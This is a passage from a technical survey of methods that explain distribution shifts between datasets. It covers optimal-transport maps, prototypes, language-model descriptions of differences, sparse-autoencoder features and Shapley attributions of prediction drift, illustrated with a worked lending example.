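A k-sparse map also uses the same k features for every record. Cuturi, Klein and Ablin (2023), in *Monge, Bregman and Occam*, let the features vary from record to record by adding a term to the cost that favors moves along few features. Chen, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Displacement-Sparse Neural Optimal Transport*, apply a similar penalty to maps that a neural network learns. They report that sparser moves often leave the mapped data further from the target.

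A k-cluster map divides the records into k groups and moves each group by its own vector. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pair each source record with its optimal-transport partner.
2. Join each pair into one long record, and cluster the long records into k groups.
3. For each group, subtract the mean of the source records from the mean of their partners.
4. Assign every source record to the group with the nearest source mean, and add that group's difference.

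Clustering the pairs keeps the source and target groups comparable. If the researchers clustered each dataset separately, they might find one large and one small group in the source but two groups of equal size in the target, with no sensible way to match them.

Both kinds of map are inherently interpretable models of the shift itself. A k-cluster map consists of k group centers and k vectors, but it can still be long. Bewley and colleagues adapted the method to explain changes in predictions and found that seven clusters could take 301 numbers to write down. It was also less faithful than their own method for this task. The groups have no simple description either, because each record belongs to the group with the nearest center. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* suggests forming the groups with a decision tree instead, which would define each group by a few thresholds.

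### How much of the shift a map explains

PercentExplained measures how much of the original distance between the datasets a map removes:

$$\text{PercentExplained} = 1 - \frac{W^2(T_{\#}P,\, Q)}{W^2(P,\, Q)}$$

It is 0% for a map that moves nothing and 100% for one that reproduces the target exactly. A bad enough map can make it negative.

Suppose the source points are 0, 0, 10, 10 and the target points are 2, 2, 20, 20. The squared distance between the datasets is (4 + 4 + 100 + 100)/4 = 52. The mean rises from 5 to 11, so a single mean shift adds 6 to every point, giving 6, 6, 16, 16. Each point is now 4 away from its target, which leaves a squared distance of 16, and PercentExplained is 1 − 16/52 = 69%. A map with two clusters adds 2 to the low points and 10 to the high ones, which raises PercentExplained to 100%.

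The analyst can raise k until another feature or cluster adds too little to justify the longer explanation. But a map that explains 85% of a shift does not describe the other 15%.

One test applied both versions of the k-sparse map to tumor data, with 443 benign tumors as the source and 239 malignant ones as the target, each described by nine features. The mean version explained 50% of the difference with four features and nearly 80% with all nine. It could not reach 100% because it only adds a constant to each feature, which doesn't change the feature's spread. The transport version explained the whole difference.

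### Census incomes and online comments

The paper's main example of a k-cluster map compares men (the source) with women (the target) in 1994 US census data. The features are age, years of education and whether the person earns more than $50,000. Overall, the share of high earners is 20 percentage points lower among women. The researchers chose four clusters because a fifth added little. In the cluster of middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, the share of high earners falls from nearly 100% among men to 38% among women. They conclude that the income gap is widest in this group and that a program against inequality could focus on it.

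That conclusion needs checking, because income was one of the features that defined the clusters. Suppose 50% of men and 25% of women are high earners, and age and education make no difference. In a cluster of high-earning men, the share of high earners starts at 100% by construction. The map must match half of these men to low-earning women, because there are too few high-earning women, so the share falls to 50%. The map would therefore show a drop of 50 points, even though the gap between men and women is 25 points at every age and education level. Comparing men and women of the same age and education would show whether the gap is widest among middle-aged graduates.

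For online comments, the researchers used k-sparse maps with about 30,000 features, one for each word. This time they chose the words that best aligned the two sets of comments.

| Source and target | Mean version, ten words | Transport version, ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about women → comments about men | 2.8% | 16.8% |
| Non-toxic → toxic comments about women | 0.3% | 10.5% |
| Non-toxic → toxic comments about men | 0.4% | 12.3% |

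The mean version does badly because it adds the same small amount of a word to every comment, even though most comments don't contain the word. The transport version can add "man" to some comments and leave others alone. In the first comparison, its first three changes were more "man", more "men" and less "woman", which together explained 10.8%.

Even the transport version leaves more than four fifths of each difference unexplained. The researchers infer from the word lists that toxic comments target individuals rather than groups, because singular words become more common and plural ones less common. But "people" also becomes more common in toxic comments about both women and men, which counts against this inference.

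### Translated image pairs

Images are harder because a single pixel means little. Kulinski and Inouye, in *Towards Explaining Image-Based Distribution Shifts*, first tried k-cluster maps on colored handwritten digits. A neural network compressed each image into 50 numbers, and the map moved those numbers by one of three vectors. The map was simple, but the 50 numbers had no individual meaning, so the researchers showed images before and after the move. These pairs separated at least two of the three changes they had built into the data, such as redder digits and darker backgrounds. The researchers chose three clusters because they knew there were three changes, but an analyst would not know the number of changes in a real shift.

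For tissue slides from five hospitals, the researchers gave up on a readable map. Instead, they trained StarGAN, an image-translation network, on more than 400,000 image patches to redraw a patch from one hospital as if it came from another. A viewer then compares the originals with their translations to find consistent changes. The main difference was in the staining. Patches became lighter when translated to one hospital and a deeper purple when translated to another. Patches with tumor cells still had them after translation. In the later paper, the researchers recommend varying the colors of training images so that a model can work on slides from a new hospital. They had also applied Grad-CAM to a domain classifier for the hospitals, but they could not act on the regions it highlighted.

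Translated pairs are a post-hoc explanation of an unreadable map, and they can leave out part of the shift. In photographs of celebrities, the same kind of network could turn blond hair brown but not make people bald. Image-translation networks tend to alter style and preserve content, so although the hospital pairs are good evidence that staining differs, they are weak evidence that the tissue is the same. Kulinski and Inouye add that what counts as content depends on the application, so the user may have to specify it.

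### When nothing has moved

A map describes a shift as movement, but often no individual has changed. Optimal transport paired men in the census with women, and benign tumors with malignant ones, because their records were similar. The paired records came from different people and different tumors.

The lender could easily misread such a map. Suppose no unemployed applicant has a high income. The smallest change that turns the old mix of applicants into the new one moves 20% of all applicants from unemployment into low-income jobs and 10% from high to low incomes. The lender might conclude that some applicants found jobs and others took pay cuts, when an advertising campaign may have attracted different people.

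*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* warns that readers may mistake its maps for causal explanations, when they probably show only correlations that hidden factors could produce. It recommends using the maps as a first step in an investigation. The maps also do not distinguish between types of shift, because the method treats a label like any other column. If the lender added repayment to the records, a map could turn some repaid loans into defaults, but it would not show whether the change came from a new mix of applicants or a new relation between income and repayment.

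### When groups change size

In *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) object that the k-cluster method handles only mean shifts between clusters and needs two datasets of the same size. They demonstrate a failure with simulated data in which the source has six clusters of 60 points, with centers on a circle of radius 10, and the target has the corresponding clusters on a circle of radius 20. The k-cluster map describes this shift almost perfectly. But when they give the target clusters random, unequal sizes while keeping the total at 360 points, some source points must go to a target cluster other than the corresponding one, and the map no longer makes sense. Their own method, which counts the records near each of several typical examples and measures their distance from it, detects both the movement and the new sizes.

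The same thing happens in the four-point example if the target is 2, 20, 20, 20. The natural description is that the low group moved by 2, the high group moved by 10, and the high group grew. But this requires one point to go from 0 to 20. A map that treats equal records alike has to send both zeros to the same place, and the closest fit sends them to 11, where there are no data. PercentExplained for this map is 73%, higher than the 69% for the sensible mean shift in the original example, so the problem can't be detected from the score.

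The "mean shifts only" criticism is accurate for k-cluster maps and the mean version of k-sparse maps, but not for translated images or the transport version of k-sparse maps, which changes each record by its own amount. The transport version would still not solve the problem, because it could reproduce 2, 20, 20, 20 exactly only by showing a record that jumps from 0 to 20.

The objection about dataset size is weaker. The published algorithms assume that both datasets have the same number of records, but the tumor experiment used 443 and 239. In the failure case, both datasets have 360 points, so the map must fail because of the unequal cluster sizes.

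The lender's shift is an extreme case of this failure, because no group moved and only the groups' shares changed. A list of those changes describes the shift better than any map.

### How the choice of distance changes the map

The map that moves the data least depends on how one measures distance, including the units. Suppose the source contains a 30-year-old who earns $50,000 and a 60-year-old who earns $20,000. In the target, the 30-year-old earns $20,000 and the 60-year-old earns $50,000. One map keeps the ages and changes each income by $30,000. The other keeps the incomes and changes each age by 30 years.

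With income in dollars, the squared distance per person is 900 million for changing incomes and 900 for changing ages, so optimal transport changes the ages. If income is measured in units of $10,000, the squared distance for changing incomes falls to 9, and optimal transport changes the incomes instead. For the census data, the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation in the source data. In this example, the same scaling gives both maps a squared distance of 4, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

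Naumann, in *Towards XAI for Optimal Transport*, adds that an unrepresentative sample can produce a wrong map, and argues that transport solutions in many dimensions are themselves black boxes. Even so, transport can be more accurate than a domain classifier. In a small example where only one of two features shifted, the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, made both features look important. The transport solution pointed almost exactly along the feature that had shifted.

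### Testing transport against known movements

To measure such errors, researchers need data in which they know what changed. In *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025) used sensor readings from the same days at two different hours. They computed the true average squared change in each feature, then gave each method readings from different days so that it could not use the true pairs. Their method, WaX, divides the Wasserstein distance among the features without building a map, according to how far matched records differ in each feature.

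In a test on house sensor readings taken six hours apart, WaX's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true changes, where 1 means identical proportions. Squared differences in means reached 0.54, and scores from a logistic-regression domain classifier reached at most 0.34. The classifier did badly because the direction that best separates two datasets can differ from the direction in which the data moved.

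Optimal pairing did not always help identify what had moved. For electricity data one hour apart, it reached 0.83, slightly less than the 0.84 from giving every feature the same score. A variant that pairs every source record equally with every target record did best, at 0.88.

If some true movements are available, they can also improve the distance. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, propose ReshapeOT, which makes moves cheaper in directions where tracked individuals have moved. From the observed pairs, it computes a matrix Σ, the average of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ, and then replaces the ordinary distance with

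$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}(I + \eta\,\Sigma)^{-1}(x-y)}$$

where I is the identity matrix and η sets how strongly the observations count. In the example with the tied maps, suppose the analyst has tracked one person whose income changed by $30,000, or two standard deviations, while their age stayed the same. With η = 1, the squared cost of changing incomes falls from 4 to 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, while the cost of changing ages stays at 4. The tie is broken, and optimal transport changes the incomes.

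With five known pairs from the house sensors, ReshapeOT reduced the average distance between predicted and true readings from 0.25 to 0.06 for readings one hour apart, and from 1.82 to 1.26 for readings six hours apart. Even a single pair helped. But wrong pairs could increase the error, which rose to 1.98 at six hours when the researchers shuffled the partners within the five pairs.

They also applied the method to the weekly positions of migrating birds in North America. With ordinary distance, optimal transport sent many birds east or west in autumn, when they mostly fly south. After the researchers added the routes of four tracked birds, the map followed the north–south corridor. The researchers had hand-picked these four as representative, so the result depends partly on what they already knew about migration.

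Naumann and colleagues say the method's most important limitation is that it needs representative movements. A hospital that follows the same patients over time may have them. The lender has movements only for people who apply more than once, and those people may differ from the new applicants who caused the shift.

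## Describing a shift through examples, prototypes and sentences

When the mix of cases changes but the cases themselves do not, the simplest way to describe the shift is to count the cases of each kind before and after. Babbar and colleagues do this with prototypes, typical records that each represent the records around them. Researchers usually build prototypes and small decision trees to classify single cases, but Babbar and colleagues use them to compare whole datasets.

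### Counting the records near each prototype

The method assigns every record in both datasets to its nearest prototype and computes two numbers for each prototype:

- Difference in share: the percentage of source records assigned to the prototype, minus the percentage of target records.
- Difference in distance: the average distance from the prototype to its source records, minus the average distance to its target records.

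With one prototype for each type of applicant, the lender's differences in share (source minus target) are +10 points for high-income workers, −30 for low-income workers and +20 for the unemployed. Every applicant matches a prototype exactly, so the differences in distance are all 0. The lender can conclude that the mix of applicants changed but no new type appeared.

The two measures also work on the example where the map failed, in which 0, 0, 10, 10 became 2, 20, 20, 20. With prototypes at 0 and 10, the low group's share falls from 50% to 25%, and its average distance from its prototype rises from 0 to 2. The high group's share rises from 50% to 75%, and its average distance rises from 0 to 10. This is the natural description of the shift, except that the distances don't show which way the points moved.

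Maps do better when whole groups move far. If the source points are 0, 0, 10 and 10 and each rises by 6, the target points are 6, 6, 16 and 16. The points at 6 are closer to 10 than to 0, so the low group seems to have vanished.

An analyst can choose prototypes by hand, use the centers of clusters or let a neural network learn them. For the census comparison of men and women, Babbar and colleagues combined three ages with three levels of education and used a shallow decision tree to assign an income to each of the nine prototypes. People of about 40 with 13 years of education and an income above $50,000 were rarer among the women. Kulinski and Inouye had singled out the same group with their map. The same caution applies here because income is part of the prototype, and only 101 of the 1,000 women earned more than $50,000, compared with 291 of the 1,000 men. Most high-income prototypes would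 therefore be rarer among women.

A prototype with many features is hard to read, so the method displays only a few, giving priority to those that vary little among nearby records and matter about equally for the prediction in both datasets. A study of credit reports split borrowers into those with external risk scores of 70 or below and those with higher scores. One displayed profile, with a single satisfactory account, one account more than 60 days overdue and a credit history of seven months, was rarer in the lower-scoring group.

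That result is odd, because 67% of the low-scoring group defaulted, compared with 26% of the high-scoring group. A possible reason is that each borrower counts toward the nearest prototype, however far away it is, so borrowers counted under this profile may not resemble it. The researchers' tests show that displaying fewer features preserves less of the structure around a prototype.

### Prototypes for signals and images

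For signals and images, a neural network first turns each example into a list of numbers. Babbar and colleagues compared 16,058 pulse recordings from smartwatches with 3,000 simulated ones this way. The differences in distance were small, but the simulator produced too few recordings like two of the prototypes and too many like a third. They suggest adding the irregular noise seen in the two underrepresented prototypes. The network was trained to reconstruct real signals and recognize an irregular heart rhythm, so its numbers may not capture differences that are irrelevant to both tasks.

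Another version trains a domain classifier that must decide by similarity to learned prototypes, with a separate set of prototypes for each dataset. The analyst then compares the two sets. In a comparison of human recordings with machine-generated speech, some of the human prototypes were silent, because people paused before speaking and the machine voices started at once. The pause is a real difference between the datasets, but it may come from how the recordings were trimmed.

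One test used two mammogram datasets with a known difference in breast density. Both contained 21,675 images of medium-density tissue, but one also had 27,224 images of denser tissue and the other had 27,224 of less dense tissue. The prototypes showed this difference, and did so again in five repetitions with resampled patients. In a test on pictures of office and home objects, the prototypes covered all 30 kinds of office object and 34 of the 35 kinds of home object, but this took 200 prototypes per dataset, which is a lot to look through.

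The researchers describe several ways the method can fail. The learned distances may not match what people consider similar. For example, some prototypes had neighbors that shared an art style but showed different objects. A classifier can also separate two datasets by their main difference and leave other differences undiscovered. There is no standard score for explanations of this kind. The researchers' score measures how much of the data the prototypes cover, so an analyst can raise it by adding prototypes.

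### Finding the records behind a change in importance

Labels from both datasets make another comparison possible. A feature may matter more for predicting the label in one dataset than in the other, and a few records may account for much of the difference. Babbar and colleagues look for these influential examples in four steps:

1. Resample each dataset several times, and for each sample collect all the small decision trees that are nearly as good as the best one.
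2. Compute each record's SHAP values under these trees and average them. Each record now has a list of importances, one per feature.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell from these lists which dataset a record came from.
4. Estimate how much leaving out each record would raise the classifier's loss, and list the records with the largest effect.

Removing the listed records makes the two datasets harder to tell apart by their importances. In the first step, a tree f is nearly as good as the best if

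$$\ell(f) \le \min_{f'} \ell(f') + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell(f) = \text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

where λ is the penalty for each extra leaf and ε sets how much worse than the best a tree may be. Researchers call the collection of such trees a Rashomon set.

If two features carry the same information, one good tree may use only the first and another only the second. Averaging over the whole set of good trees gives credit to both features.

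The third step resembles the detector in *Explanation Shift*, but here each dataset has its own trees, so the importances can also reflect concept shift.

The most useful list came from the credit study, which picked out the 50 most influential of the 4,559 borrowers with scores above 70. On average, 99% of these borrowers' accounts had never been delinquent. They also had longer credit histories than the rest of the group and no recent credit inquiries on record, yet 44 of the 50 had defaulted. A lender would want to investigate these people, because most of them defaulted without showing the usual warning signs. Deleting them from the training data would make the datasets more alike but hide a real risk.

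In the census data, the 50 most influential of the 1,000 women averaged 46 years of age and 13.4 years of education, compared with 36 and 9.9 for all the women. Of the 50, 38 earned $50,000 or less. The researchers conclude that highly educated women with low incomes largely explain why feature importance differs between the sexes. However, the other 24% of the influential women earned more than $50,000, compared with 10% of all the women. The influential women's incomes are therefore low only for their level of education, and confirming the conclusion would require comparing them with equally educated men.

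The researchers tested the method in several ways:

- They removed single records and retrained the classifier. The loss changed about as much as the method had estimated.
- They removed growing numbers of influential records. The importances in the two datasets moved closer together at first, but then the improvement usually stopped or reversed, so a short list is better.
- They varied the number of near-optimal trees. The list settled down once there were on the order of a hundred.
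- They resampled one dataset five times and ranked the influential records in the other. The rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.99.

The last test did not change the dataset that contained the ranked records, so it doesn't show that a new sample of women or borrowers would produce the same profile.

### Letting a language model propose the differences

Babbar and colleagues consider prototypes unsuitable for text because the distance between two sentences has no clear meaning. They instead took a collection of answers written by people and by ChatGPT, and had a language model reply to five yes-or-no questions about each one. The model classified 23% of the human answers and 93% of the ChatGPT answers as formal. A logistic regression on the five replies identified whether a person or ChatGPT had written an answer with 85% accuracy. The accuracy fell to 45% after a language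 model rewrote the ChatGPT answers informally.

The researchers take this as evidence that the two collections had become more similar. But they used the old classifier, and the rewriting introduced a new difference. Technical references had appeared in 35% of both human and ChatGPT answers, but after the rewriting they appeared in only 18% of the ChatGPT answers. A retrained classifier might still tell the two collections apart.

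Someone also had to think of the five questions, but a language model can do this too. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defined the task as finding a sentence that is true more often of one collection of texts than of another. *GSCLIP* (2022) took a similar approach to images, with one component generating descriptions and another selecting among them.

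Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, score a sentence h by its validity:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

Here A and B are the two collections, and T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. Suppose the lender's application form has a space for comments. If "mentions a rent increase" is true of 30% of the new comments and 10% of the old ones, its validity is 0.2. Such a sentence could reveal a cause of the fall in repayment that is missing from the lender's table.

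In their system, GPT-3 reads samples from both collections and proposes 60 sentences. A second language model estimates T for each text, and the system keeps the sentences with a p-value below 0.001. The user also states a goal, which helps exclude sentences that are true but irrelevant. For example, if the user wants to compare the style of high-scoring and low-scoring essays, "achieves higher scores" is true by definition but irrelevant. With a stated goal, the system proposed relevant sentences 31% more often.

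VisDiff (Dunlap et al., 2024) extended the approach to large sets of images. According to *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts VisDiff to radiology, a proposer generates candidate differences from small random samples, and a ranker then scores each candidate on the full sets. The ranker uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. According to *ImageSet2Text* (2025), VisDiff samples three times and collects 30 candidates in total.

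The ranker cannot recover a difference that the proposer never suggests. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) gave their proposer 20 images from each set in each of three rounds. An object that appears in 1% of the target images has a 55% chance of being absent from all 60 sampled. To test the effect of rarity, they mixed unrelated images into both sets. Accuracy stayed stable until these images made up about half of each set and then fell quickly, and no method worked reliably for very rare differences. Rare objects can be important in driving, and in one dataset only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles were ambulances.

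### Comparing datasets by sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder avoids the sampling problem by checking every text or image for thousands of features at once. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run each text through a language model and record which of the autoencoder's 65,536 features become active. They then subtract each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other. This is the same difference in share as before, calculated for features instead of prototypes. One language model is enough to process all the texts, whether people or other models wrote them.

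Each feature comes with a short label that another language model wrote after seeing text that activates the feature and text that doesn't. Some labels are wrong, so the researchers relabel the 200 features with the largest differences and have a language model summarize them in at most ten sentences. Another model then checks each sentence against every text. When the researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other models, they found that it clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often. Methods that relied on language models alone cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

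In tests with known differences, the top features scored 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. A score of 1 means the feature is the same as the true difference, and 0.5 means it is related. Some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, for example, one top feature's label described transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. In one test, both datasets contain pictures of dogs, but only the first has dogs with surfboards and only the second has dogs with motorcycles. These distinguishing images make up about 5% to 50% of a dataset. The researchers measured how close each method's description was to the true label, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction in a space of word meanings.

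| Method | Average similarity to the true label |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.30 |
| Density ratio | 0.47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 |
| Sparse autoencoder and density ratio | 0.68 |

The density-ratio method trains a domain classifier, picks the ten images most typical of each dataset and has language models describe how the two groups differ. It helps when the autoencoder has no feature for the relevant object. VisDiff became less accurate as the distinguishing images became rarer, while the autoencoder method did not.

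The autoencoder method could also compare datasets with a total of over a million images. But the average similarity on those datasets was only 0.41, and the descriptions could be misleading. For example, after the researchers removed a class of protective covers from one dataset, the closest description was "armor".

### Catching false and vague sentences

A language model can output a difference between two datasets that doesn't exist. Truetsch and colleagues took pairs of image sets with a known difference and shuffled each pair together to make two statistically identical sets. A single model that received 100 images from each new set and ranked its own suggestions still output the original difference in 35% of cases, presumably because it could distinguish the two kinds of images within the mixture. A separate ranker prevents most of these errors, because both shuffled sets match the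 suggested sentence equally well on average.

A ranker that scores suggestions on the same data they came from may still give high scores to chance patterns. Zhong and colleagues set aside half of their data, but only the human raters use that half. The automatic filter runs on the half that GPT-3 has already sampled.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates a test on held-out data. The test compares a language model's responses to the same prompts before and after a modification. One model reads 20 pairs of responses and writes a sentence about how the two versions differ. Another receives the sentence and a response to a new prompt, without being told which version wrote the response, and scores how well the response fits the sentence's description of each version. A sentence is useful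 if these scores separate the two versions.

To limit false positives, the researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With m sentences, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the first k sentences. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted sentences should be false. If no real difference exists, the chance of accepting any sentence is at most 5%.

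One of the modified models had been trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, where this training had probably changed little, none of the 135 proposed sentences passed. On prompts that ask for facts about people and other subjects, where a side effect was plausible, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, and they described the model's answers as vaguer and less accurate.

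A sentence can pass the test even if parts of it are false. Sentences score well if they help tell the versions apart, so the test favors long sentences that combine several differences. Pope and colleagues also gave a model 36 known personas, one at a time. Sentences that named the persona had an average AUC of 0.96, but sentences that missed it still reached 0.90, often by describing a related trait. The researchers have a language model sort the accepted sentences into themes to make the results easier to read, but they do not test the themes.

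A true sentence may also describe only a slight difference. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston and found outside evidence for all eight of their top sentences, including one about more people being in construction zones in Singapore. Some of the eight had AUCs of about 0.54, so they barely help tell which city a single image came from. An analyst should report the size of each difference along with the sentence.

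Held-out data cannot correct for a biased judge. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how conclusions about two groups can change when a language model, rather than a person, labels the texts. Suppose no comment on the lender's forms mentions a rent increase, but the judge wrongly finds one in 5% of old comments and 15% of new ones, perhaps because the new applicants write differently. The sentence would have a validity of 0.1, and it would score about the same on held-out data because the judge would make the same mistakes there. The lender would have to read a sample of comments from each period to find the error.

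## Explaining why the model's predictions changed

The new mix of applicants raised the tree's mean prediction from 0.53 to 0.58. More applicants have jobs, but fewer of those with jobs have high incomes, and the lender wants to know how much each change contributed. A rise in predictions can affect the lender long before any loan comes due. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of a lender that reaches its quarterly loan target within a month because the applicants differ from the training data.

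Comparing features one at a time may not reveal why the predictions changed. In another of their examples, a model computes xz + y + z. The source records are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), and the target records are (3, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both datasets, yet the mean prediction falls from 8.7 to 7.7 because the values now occur in different combinations.

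### Shapley values for the splits of a tree

Bewley and colleagues' ShapShift uses the structure of a decision tree to explain changes in its mean prediction. Each record follows the tree's questions to a leaf with a fixed prediction. The mean therefore depends only on the probability of each answer among the records that reach the question. If the mean changes, at least one of these probabilities must have changed, so ShapShift computes a Shapley value for each of them.

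The lender's tree has two such probabilities. The share of applicants with jobs rose from 0.6 to 0.8, and the share of workers with high incomes fell from 0.5 to 0.25. The Shapley calculation needs the mean prediction for every combination of old and new values.

| Share with jobs | Share of workers with high incomes | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (source) | 0.5 (source) | 0.53 |
| 0.8 (target) | 0.5 (source) | 0.64 |
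| 0.6 (source) | 0.25 (target) | 0.485 |
| 0.8 (target) | 0.25 (target) | 0.58 |

Changing employment first raises the mean by 0.11, and changing it second raises the mean by 0.095, so its Shapley value is +0.1025. Changing income first lowers the mean by 0.045, and changing it second lowers it by 0.06, so its Shapley value is −0.0525. The small rise of 0.05 is the sum of two larger changes in opposite directions.

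This explanation fully accounts for the rise in the predictions, but it leaves out the fall in repayment, which does not affect them. A lender who read only this explanation might take the rise in employment as good news.

### Explaining the change in actual repayment

Once repayment data arrive, the lender can also ask why the actual repayment rate fell from 0.53 to 0.46. Economists have long used the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to answer such questions. It splits the difference in mean outcome between two groups into a part due to differences in their characteristics and a part due to differences in how those characteristics relate to the outcome.

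The result can depend heavily on the order of the changes. If the lender changes the mix of applicants first, the mix adds 0.05 and the new repayment rates subtract 0.12. If the lender changes the repayment rates first, they subtract 0.06 and the mix subtracts another 0.01. The new mix therefore seems to help or hurt depending on the order. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion in this way. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) averages the two orders, which here gives +0.02 for the mix and −0.09 for the repayment rates.

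The original decomposition assumes a linear relation, and some ways of extending it to other models produce false results. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows this with functional ANOVA, which divides a model into a constant and separate terms for its features. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ in both groups, but the mean of x₁ is 0 in one and 5 in the other. Functional ANOVA centers each term on its own group's data, so the first feature's term is x₁ in one group and x₁ − 5 in the other. An analyst who compared the terms would wrongly conclude that the relation had changed. ShapShift avoids this problem for a single tree because the predictions in the leaves stay fixed.

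### Other ways to choose the factors

Attributing the change in predictions to the shares of the three groups of applicants is difficult because the shares must add up to 1. If the lender raises the share of low-income workers from 0.3 to 0.6, the other shares have to shrink, and there is no single right way to shrink them. In an example from Bewley and colleagues, this approach gave a leaf a Shapley value of +0.017 even though its share had not changed. The probabilities at the splits don't have this problem, because each can change while the others stay the same.

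Shanbhag and colleagues instead replace one feature at a time with values from the other dataset. This creates records that pair one applicant's job with another's income, and the data do not determine which applicants to pair. Suppose no unemployed applicant in either dataset has a high income. If the lender pairs old incomes with new employment answers at random, 6% of the resulting records still describe unemployed people with high incomes.

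Koh reduces the problem by using optimal transport to pair similar records. If the lender pairs old and new applicants so that as few answers as possible change, employment gets +0.08 and income −0.03. These values also add up to 0.05, but they differ from ShapShift's because they assume different incomes for the added workers. When ShapShift changes employment alone, it assumes that half of the added workers have high incomes, as half of the workers in the source data do. With the pairing, the added workers keep the low incomes they had while unemployed.

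*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) takes its factors from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Each factor is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. According to *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), the attribution depends on the order in which the factors change, so the 2021 method averages over all orders. To use this method, the analyst has to know the correct graph, whereas ShapShift needs only the tree. But the lender's tree can't show why employment rose. Explaining that would require knowledge of the labor market or of how the lender finds applicants.

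### Forests and the unexplained share

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. The splits of one tree do not fully determine the forest's mean prediction, because two applicants in the same leaf of that tree may land in different leaves of the others. ShapShift therefore computes the forest's mean prediction within each leaf of the chosen tree, before and after the shift. It treats the change in all these leaf means as one extra factor, whose Shapley value is the part that the tree's splits leave unexplained:

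$$\text{PercentUnexplained} = 100 \times \frac{|\phi_{\text{leaf means}}|}{|\mu_Q - \mu_P|}$$

Here μ_P and μ_Q are the forest's mean predictions on the source and target data. For example, suppose the lender explained its model with a tree that had only the employment question. The mean prediction for workers would fall from 0.75 to 0.675, because fewer of them have high incomes. Employment would still get +0.1025, but the −0.0525 would be unexplained. The unexplained part would be 105% of the total change in size, which is possible because the two contributions have opposite signs.

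ShapShift repeats the analysis for every tree in the forest and keeps the tree with the smallest unexplained share. Bewley and colleagues tried this on a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether a breast tumor is malignant. The predicted malignancy rate was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those reported in that month. The unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% across the trees. Using the best tree, ShapShift attributed most of the fall to a rise in cases with two or fewer normal nucleoli, a measurement of the cell nucleus.

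Larger forests tended to have a smaller unexplained share because they offer more trees to choose from. But a small share can also be a coincidence. If the forest's mean prediction rises in some leaves and falls in others, the changes can cancel out, and choosing the tree with the smallest share out of 100 makes this more likely. An analyst can check for this by comparing the forest's mean prediction in each leaf before and after the shift.

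Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for large trees. One shortcut is to keep only the most important splits near the top. When a 1,000-leaf tree that predicts public health coverage was reduced to 15 leaves, the analysis took 1.12 seconds and left 6.8% unexplained. The method fails if no source records or no target records reach one of the splits, because the probability there is undefined.

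### Surrogate trees for neural networks

A neural network has no splits, so ShapShift fits a surrogate tree to it. An ordinary surrogate groups cases with similar predictions. To explain a shift, however, the important thing is that the network's mean prediction within each leaf stays the same. ShapShift therefore chooses splits that reduce the total of

$$I(l) = \bigl(P(l) + Q(l)\bigr)\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_P[f \mid l] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f \mid l]\,\bigr|$$

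where P(l) and Q(l) are the shares of source and target records in leaf l, and f is the network's prediction. In the tree with only the employment question, the leaf for workers scores (0.6 + 0.8) × 0.075 = 0.105 and the leaf for the unemployed scores 0. Splitting the workers by income brings the total to 0.

The new rule made a large difference for a network that predicts diabetes. The predicted diabetes rate was 8.3 percentage points higher among people with a high family risk than among those with a low one. With ten leaves, an ordinary surrogate left 73% of this difference unexplained, compared with 8.1% for the new kind. The new tree attributed most of the difference to three changes:

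- Fewer people had an insulin measurement of 125 or less.
- Among those who did, fewer had a body mass index of 39.75 or less.
- Among those with higher insulin, fewer were 46 or younger.

For a network that predicts whether people repay home equity loans, the improvement was moderate.

A tree can do well by this rule and still imitate the network badly. For example, a leaf gets a perfect score if half the network's predictions in it are 0.1 and half are 0.9, both before and after the shift. Bewley and colleagues also do not report the unexplained share on held-out data, where a tree grown to minimize it might do worse. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves for a simple setting that a black-box model can make obviously discriminatory decisions that do not show up in a surrogate decision tree.

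### Results on census data

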